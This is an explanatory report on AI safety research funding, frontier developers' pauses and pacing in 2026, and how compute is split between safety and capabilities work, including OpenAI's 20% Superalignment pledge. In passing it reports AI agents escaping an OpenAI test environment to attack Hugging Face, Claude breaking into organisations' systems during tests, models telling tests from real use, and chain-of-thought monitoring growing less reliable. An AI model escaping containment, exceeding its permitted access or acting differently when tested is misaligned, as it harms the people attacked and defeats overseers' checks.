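# AI safety research funding and developers' commitments to put safety ahead of speed

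## What it means to put safety ahead of speed

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the world's most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Since 2018, developers have made a series of public promises to study the dangers of their models, test for them, and hold back if safeguards fall behind. Most of these are voluntary commitments, meaning that no AI-specific law required them. Keeping one can require money or time, and a rival may overtake a company that slows down.

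Developers' promises to put safety ahead of speed came under strain in July 2026, when AI agents (models that use software tools to pursue a goal with little supervision) escaped an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. By the end of November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped or postponed some training. These decisions slowed different things depending on the kind of work they affected and the stage at which they were made.

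### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research aims to make AI models do more, or do it better or more cheaply. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several current approaches. Developers train larger models on more data. They also teach models to write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering, which has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs, which gives it similar skill at lower cost. Frontier developers do most of the leading work, partly because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues estimate. Customers and investors supply the money. Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 alone raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training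 of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Safety research is work meant to prevent serious harm from AI models. It includes alignment, which means making a model pursue only what its developers and users intend. It also includes testing for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computers without human help, and building monitors that watch a model for signs of misconduct. Developers pay their own safety teams out of the same budgets that fund capabilities research. Outside the companies, university groups, nonprofits such as the evaluation organisation METR, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute do the research. Foundations and governments pay for much of this outside work. Outsiders are at a disadvantage because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the public knows little about how developers build and safeguard leading models, and least of all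 about models that a company uses only in-house.

Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring had been "very intertwined with general AI progress". In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for the kind of answer people prefer. This alignment technique was also key to making the first AI assistants work. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written-out reasoning, became possible only after capabilities researchers had built models that reason in words. A company could reasonably classify such projects as either safety or capabilities work, so any figure for "safety spending" depends on how the company classified them.

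### How a frontier model is made, and what a delay slows

The first main stage is pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips working together. A delay at this stage pushes back a whole generation of models. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pre-training to January 2027. Smaller in-house projects continued in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and the company used the time to rework its training data and strengthen security. A run that starts six weeks late with better data and methods may lose less than six weeks of progress.

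Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer sets the model tasks, rewarding good performance and penalising bad, to improve skills such as mathematics and programming. OpenAI intervened at this stage after the Hugging Face attack because some of these tasks let the model run code and use tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs went ahead. Work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, 刘 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause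 would affect later releases. Customers may therefore not notice any effect for months.

Developers test models during training and again before release, so slower testing delays every decision that depends on the results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI staff told a security conference in early August that the company was slowing its testing while it upgraded its security practices. Testing had itself become a hazard, since the Hugging Face attack began in a test. Extra weeks of testing also provide less assurance than they once did, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, a trend Bengio and colleagues count among the main developments of the past year.

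Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, often before or without public release. Delaying internal deployment affects the speed of research most directly, because developers now use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic is trying out a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build more capable successors, which then do the same. For 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use it for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, provided the company has judged the model safe for internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

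Public release comes last. Delaying it keeps the model from customers and from people who would misuse it. It also costs the company revenue and denies rivals outputs that they could distil. But it need not slow research, because the company can keep using the model internally to build its successor and can run experiments on chips that would have served customers. Without limits on internal use, a delay could widen the gap between what the developer has and what everyone else can see. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of the development of its model Astra, as well as its release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also announced a staged release, with the most advanced hacking abilities going first to a small group of testers.

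News reports use "pause" for all of these. Strictly, a pause is a complete but temporary stop to a training run or a class of AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of model capabilities without stopping it.

### Spending more, meeting conditions and going slower

Developers' statements conflate three promises that require different levels of sacrifice. The easiest to make is to devote more money, staff or compute to safety. OpenAI made this kind of promise in August, when it said it was continuing "to invest aggressively in alignment research". So did Amodei (2026), who claimed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. Neither statement gives a number, so outsiders cannot check them.

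A promise to meet conditions before continuing is more demanding. It is usually made in a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework sets capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen safeguards or halt. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which triggered extra safeguards during development as well as before release. How much such a promise delays a developer depends on how well prepared it is, and there is no delay if the safeguards are ready when the model crosses the threshold.

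A developer that promises to go slower gives up speed even when no test has failed. Anthropic's decision to postpone pre-training is the clearest case so far, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The promise is still weak, because Anthropic presents its measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* pointed out.

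A company can spend more on safety and still speed up, because its budget is not fixed. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and gives 10 to safety. A year later it has 300 units and gives 45 to safety. Safety's share has risen from 10% to 15%, and the company can truthfully say it more than quadrupled its safety compute. But the compute for everything else has grown from 90 units to 255. Some safety work also makes products better, as human feedback did, which helps fund the next round of capabilities research. In mid-August 2026, Anthropic still insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it halted some of its reinforcement learning.

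Safety spending slows a company when it uses scarce resources, such as compute or experienced engineers. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Those already moved came mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models) teams. Experienced engineers are hard to replace in a few weeks, so a transfer on that scale probably slows the company somewhat, though Anthropic has not estimated by how much.

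### The case for speed and the case for caution

The humanitarian case for speed is that delay postpones cures. Amodei, who now argues for slowing down, also makes this case. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly raise economic growth, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Competition with China is the most influential argument in Washington against slowing down. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Donald Trump refused in September to start "putting on brakes", saying the United States leads China "by a lot". Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of a lead that size, if it made the finished model a full six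 weeks late.

Pachocki finds a different argument strongest, which is that defenders need much smarter models soon to protect computer systems and other infrastructure against dangerous AI built by someone else. He adds that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Safety researchers also need capable models to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compares studying them to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks a slowdown does make sense in 2026, because current models misbehave in instructive ways and an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. His argument justifies having built the current models but gives much less reason to hurry to build the next ones.

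The case for caution starts with incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. That attack did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet. Pachocki reports that chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI's main means of checking its models, is becoming less reliable as the models improve. He believes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Both men run or help run companies that profit from speed, which gives their warnings some weight, although such warnings can also serve as advertising.

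AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, which leaves policymakers with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

Some critics think developers are not nearly cautious enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) maintains that a full pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. He also objects that Amodei asserts that safe development is possible without explaining why. Much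 of the disagreement is about this last point, because a modest slowdown may be enough if careful engineering can make the risks very small, but a few extra weeks or months will not help much if it can't.

### Chronology, 2018 to December 2026

Several of the dates for July to September 2026 come from a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter, promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level AI first, and to assist it.
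- February 2019: OpenAI withholds the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then releases it in November.
- 2021: Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- March 2023: An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- July 2023: OpenAI promises a fifth of the compute it has secured to date to research on aligning superintelligent AI.
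- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework.
- November 2023: Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks.
- 2025: Twelve companies publish or update safety frameworks, by the count of Bengio and colleagues.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.
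- 28 July 2026: More than 1,000 industry employees ask the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, a petition covered in AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).
- 30 July 2026: Anthropic discloses that Claude broke into the systems of three organisations during tests.
- 7 August 2026: OpenAI slows the release of Astra.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI announces its two-week stop to some reinforcement learning.
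- 28 August 2026: OpenAI restarts the large training run that it had held back.
- 2 September 2026: Anthropic's temporary halt to some reinforcement learning becomes public, in a report by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing and commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with continuing access like that of an employee.
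- 25–26 September 2026: OpenAI pauses training of its latest models, its second such halt in three months.
- 28 September 2026: OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raise safety concerns.
- October 2026: Anthropic agrees to an independent evaluation by METR.
- November 2026: METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces the pre-training delay and the 14-day wait.
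- 30 November 2026: OpenAI calls for shared standards at successive capability thresholds, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.
- December 2026: Pre-training of Anthropic's next model remains on hold until at least January 2027.

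## Grants for safety research from foundations, governments and companies

Safety researchers outside the frontier developers depend mainly on philanthropy, and most of that money comes from one funder. Manifund, a small grant platform, lists 13 funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Together they gave about $566 million in 2025 and are expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, supplied 72% of the 2025 total and is expected to supply 54% of the 2026 total. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

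| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Commitments, some of them spread over several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no list of grants published |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target in hiring materials, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit, including some giving outside AI |
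| Astralis Foundation | No annual figure | $100M | Year-end target; over $60M raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Grants recommended in the main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected size of first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate; winners not announced |
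| BlueDot Impact | almost nothing | $11M | Projected from $9.1M by 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No annual figure | about $10M | One year's share of a €50M pledge |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Projected from $7.05M by 1 November |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Includes its predecessor's remaining money |

Some money is counted twice in these figures. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. Manifund thinks such overlaps are too small to change the overall picture. That seems right, because leaving out BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund would still leave about $1.78 billion for 2026. A bigger problem is that much of this money has not yet reached researchers.

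Coefficient Giving counts a grant when it commits the money. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking put its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and bringing them into the field) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Research spending will rise more slowly than the commitments because some grants cover several years. The grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, covers two years, and the $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. Manifund's higher figure for 2025 comes from the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks more broadly.

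The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes by late September 2026 and had paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy that Manifund relays. In June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. Research on the models themselves will get only part of the programme's $250 million, because the programme also covers defences against biological and computer attacks and AI's effects on young people.

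### Public money and company gifts

Britain announced an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute on 24 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The institute tests models itself, so some of the £120 million will presumably pay for that testing rather than for grants. It also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the nonprofit Halcyon Futures all paid into it. The backers have not published their shares, so outsiders can't tell how much comes from the companies whose models the research is about.

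The US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run AI Forge, which funds university-led research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, robustness and assurance. Its second cycle offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for the new alignment organisation Resolution, is more than 100 times as large.

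| Source | Amount | Form | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, for the AI Security Institute | £120M | Cash | Announced October 2026 |
| Alignment Project | Over £27M | Pooled fund | Backers' shares unpublished |
| AI Forge | About $1.5M per award | Cash | Abstracts due November 2026 |
| Nvidia | $250M over five years | Compute | Pledged October 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10M | Cash | Mostly paid out in 2024 and 2025 |
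| Mercor | $5M | Research costs and experts' time | Pledged September 2026 |

The largest company gift in the table is from the chipmaker Nvidia, and it consists entirely of compute. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that the gift is worth $50 million a year for five years and is for testing AI agents and strengthening safeguards. The compute will support work at the University of Oxford, Imperial College and University College London. Compute is a real expense for safety researchers, and Coefficient now encourages the groups it funds to budget more for it. But universities can't pay salaries with it, and the dollar figure is a valuation of Nvidia's own product, which may cost the company much less to supply.

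AI developers have contributed modest sums. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Several philanthropies and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also contributed. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that shared more than $5 million. The projects include monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users and tests of how far AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. The whole fund is just over $10 million, about 1% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

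### How funders choose

Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, though it also renews old grants and invites some proposals. Since its staff came to expect powerful AI sooner, they have put more effort into starting new organisations. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from spring 2026, describes the method. Staff identify a gap, such as a shortage of specialised outside auditors, then look for a founder and help that person start quickly. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications.

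Approval has become quick, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. Quicker reviews make sense if powerful AI may arrive within a few years, but they leave less time to notice a bad idea. One commenter on the recruiting post cited Coefficient's own early grant to OpenAI as a reason to be careful.

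Twelve part-time recommenders assessed applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and Tallinn and Moskovitz supplied the money. They had expected to give $14 million to $28 million, but the round ended with $63 million in recommended grants to 114 organisations. The chief executive of the company that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators recommended never got through. For urgent cases, about 40 people can each approve quick grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000.

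BlueDot makes small "rapid grants" and usually decides within a week. By November it had made 1,181 of them, averaging about $3,000. Larger groups combine money from several funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, received over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund among the main supporters. FAR.AI will use part of the money to expand its technical research team.

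Only some of this money goes to technical research, and the published figures do not show exactly how much. Coefficient's total combines research with security and fieldbuilding. The grants it has singled out in 2026 lean towards research, with at least $240 million going to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute. Tallinn's priorities, by contrast, include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches. Astralis builds up expertise and international cooperation in Asia and Europe, while BlueDot pays people to change careers. Safety researchers will therefore get at most $1.85 billion from these funders, and probably much less.

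### Whether the field can use more

Coefficient considers staff time, not money, the main limit on its work. By Manifund's count, 43 of Coefficient's 119 grantmaking staff work on AI teams, and expected commitments for 2026 come to about $23 million for each of those 43. According to the recruiting post, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year.

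A commenter who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe and named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could each put another $10 million to good use. The fund's temporary evaluators allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work. The commenter argued that either this quick method works and Coefficient could copy it, or it does harm and the fund should stop using it.

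The post's author replied that good organisations may still have funding gaps for several reasons. Some may want donors other than Coefficient, and others may have received a grant too recently for another review. Some are waiting for a review that nobody has time to do. Others could do useful work with more money, but Coefficient could fund more useful work elsewhere. This last reason doesn't involve a lack of staff, so the shortage of grantmakers explains only part of the unspent money.

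Open calls suggest that many small projects go unfunded. When the new programme grantmaking.ai offered $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the programme had enough money for only 33. Large projects are harder to find, because they need founders and managers as well as researchers. Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them, and in September it opened a call for founders, offering funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient is itself short of experienced managers, which limits how many junior grantmakers it can hire and supervise.

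More money can attract people from AI companies, and Coefficient encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries to do so. Some of the extra funding will then go to raises for existing researchers instead of new hires, so tripling the field's budget in a year would probably not triple its research that year.

### The money expected from Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 could bring philanthropy far larger sums. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels: a company fund, employees' donations and the founders' pledge. The first two were together worth about $144 billion at the 23 November closing price of $87.64 a share, calculated with a method from the news site TechCrunch. The founders' pledge was worth another $112 billion at the offer price of $83.

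The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is the firmest of the three, because the company has already put in 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* that the company may add another 2% for every 50% rise in its value, at the board's discretion. Anthropic owns the fund outright and has set no timetable for payouts.

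About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation scheme. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each share pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch valued the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the company's match at roughly $53 billion, based on a price of $95 a share. Many employees will give through donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor claim the tax benefit now and choose a charity later. The law sets no minimum annual payout for these accounts, so the money could stay there for years.

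The founders' pledge is the least certain. All seven promise to give away 80% of their personal shares, but Anthropic's stock market filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They could also keep control of the company. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that the founders vote as a bloc through a special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A founder can give away 98% of their original stake and still help decide how the bloc votes.

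Little of this money can move before 2027. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must fix the price, number and date of each sale in advance. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the prospectus's staggered schedule. The largest release, up to 3 billion shares, is due after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on the 180th day, in mid-May, whichever comes first. The founders may have to hold most of their shares until November 2027, although some could become available around mid-May.

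Anthropic has not earmarked any of the Public Benefit Fund for safety research. The uses it has suggested include gifts to established nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that it also gave AI's effects on jobs as an example. Its other recent promises, which also set nothing aside for safety research, are $200 million for work on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. It also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards but does no safety research. If a tenth of the $144 billion went to AI safety over ten years, it would still supply about $1.4 billion a year, roughly three-quarters of what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026.

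### When donors have a stake in the companies

Safety groups could come to depend on money from the company they are supposed to judge. Anthropic's safety framework, as revised in February 2026, requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews. Karnofsky also co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes these ties and discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

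Donors can influence groups without attaching conditions to grants, because a group that hopes for a grant in 2027 has a reason to soften its criticism in 2026. Donors also choose whom to fund, and people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares may prefer groups that help companies reduce risks without slowing them down. Karnofsky has made a practical case for such work. Transformer doubts that PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, will receive much of the money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, already accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests.

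Funders have taken some steps to separate their giving from their investments. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. When Coefficient invests in AI companies, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that its policy grants cannot raise the value of its holdings. These arrangements address personal profit but do less about friendships and shared opinions, which could influence even a grantmaker who owns no shares.

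A wider range of donors offers better protection. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, who won't all favour the same groups, and Tallinn already funds efforts to restrict AI. Astralis goes further and accepts no money from major AI companies or their staff. Few reviewers could easily do the same, because Coefficient's grantmakers say that money from other sources is scarcer than their own. An independent intermediary can also disappear. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, managed the AI Safety Fund until it announced its own closure in June 2025, and the developers' industry body then took over.

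## Staff and computing power for safety inside AI companies

Safety teams at frontier developers compete with product and capabilities teams for engineers and chips, and executives decide how to divide them, mostly out of public view. OpenAI's process is the best documented. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, helps decide which ideas get compute. In late 2025, this involved ranking about 300 projects in a research lab of 500 people, according to Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025).

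AI companies reassign computing power more often than new staff, who usually stay on the team they join for a while. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) describes a compute budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, plus extra "flex" compute that researchers could request for new projects between reassessments. In early 2026, researchers still had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026).

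People close to OpenAI told the newspaper that executives often turned down researchers who did not work on large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, or gave them too little compute to test their ideas. Chen rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research takes up most of OpenAI's compute and investment. The dispute suggests that a project can be turned down or given too little compute when executives think it has little to do with the main product. However, the dispute was not about safety, and most alignment researchers do work on language models.

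### Why compute is often scarcer than staff

Safety researchers need a lot of compute, partly because a method that keeps a small model honest may fail on a large one, so they eventually have to train or run the large one. Measuring how often an agent misbehaves can also take thousands of runs, because the worst behaviour may be rare.

Researchers increasingly use compute as extra labour, too. OpenAI (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. By November the median had reached $2,400, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, which is comparable to a well-paid engineer's salary. Constantin's (2026) *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* reported that OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays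 for every human workday in early September. A safety team with few chips therefore also has less labour than a team whose agents run all day.

Every chip also has another profitable use. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI lacks enough compute even for its top two priorities. A company can move chips from a safety experiment to a product almost at once. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent tests, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Around that time, OpenAI shifted resources from experimental work to its language models.

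Researchers are harder to redeploy than computing power, and they can leave for a competitor. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and he reports that those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Being able to leave gives safety researchers some bargaining power over how a company treats them, but the company can employ them and still give them too little compute to do their work.

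### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI worded its promise of computing power in two ways. It wrote at the top that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort", and further down that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

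In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", so the amount it owed did not increase as it bought more. If it had secured 100 units by then, it owed 20. If its compute later grew to 500 units, those 20 would be 4% of the total. Many people later described the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, which would have been a far larger commitment for a company that was growing quickly.

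OpenAI also never settled how to spread the 20% over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 20% or 5% each year. The commitment could also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. In that case, OpenAI could have delivered almost nothing by May 2024 without yet breaking the commitment.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its quarterly budget was far smaller, and executives routinely rejected its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and the sources said others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the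 shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

All six sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both. None gave a figure for what the team received. But Leike made the same complaint under his own name when he resigned, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". The refused flex requests are the most damaging part of the account, because a plan to provide most of the computing power in later years could explain a small first-year budget, but not why executives kept refusing requests from a team so far below its promised total.

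The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Altman, who soon returned as chief executive. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. The team's compute seems to have depended on its standing with executives, because no agreed formula guaranteed it a share.

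OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into its four-year programme, and reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. Sutskever and Leike had just left. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X that they were grateful for his work and that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. They gave no figure for compute, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

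In a letter in summer 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its promise to spend 20% of its computing resources on AI safety research, and requested an answer by 13 August. On 1 August, Altman wrote in a public post, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company", as it had said in July 2023.

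OpenAI's July 2023 announcement had said something different. Altman's version left out "secured to date", which might have made the promise larger, since OpenAI had far more compute by then. But it also counted many more kinds of work. The 2023 announcement described Superalignment as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. Under Altman's wording, that existing work could count towards the 20%, so the company might have met the target without giving any more compute to the problem Superalignment was meant to solve.

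The original text gives OpenAI a partial defence. In it, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute, so the team was never clearly entitled to the whole 20%. OpenAI could easily support this defence with a table of how much compute each team used on superintelligence alignment between July 2023 and May 2024, but Altman's post included no such figures.

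### The compute OpenAI moved in 2026

OpenAI shifted resources towards safety again in August 2026, when it slowed some of its training after the Hugging Face attack (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, TIME). Altman told Heath that the slowdown had redirected significant compute and a significant number of researchers to alignment and monitoring, according to The Deep View, an AI newsletter. In September, Chen reportedly told MIT Technology Review that 5% to 10% of compute had moved from training new models to safety.

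Chen's figure most naturally means 5% to 10% of all OpenAI's compute. If Chen meant only the compute used for training, the shift was smaller. For example, if half of OpenAI's chips train new models, moving 5% to 10% of that half would shift only 2.5% to 5% of the total. Either way, the figure describes a change and doesn't show safety's current share, so it can't be compared with the 20% of 2023.

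A shift like this is also easy to undo. If OpenAI sets compute budgets as often as it did in 2024, executives could reverse the move at the next quarterly review without announcing it. Growth could also cancel the slowdown in training, even if safety kept its added chips. If OpenAI had moved a tenth of its total compute from training to safety, it could bring training back to its earlier level by adding only about 10% to the total and giving all of it to training.

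Computing power freed by a safety restriction does not automatically go to safety researchers. According to OpenAI figures that Constantin reported, the chips allocated to Astra fell by 59.2% after the company imposed its August restrictions, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2% and the total barely changed. Astra must therefore have been using about 23% of the total beforehand, and about 13% of the total must have moved to other models. OpenAI's staff were apparently doing about as much computing as before, but with less capable models.

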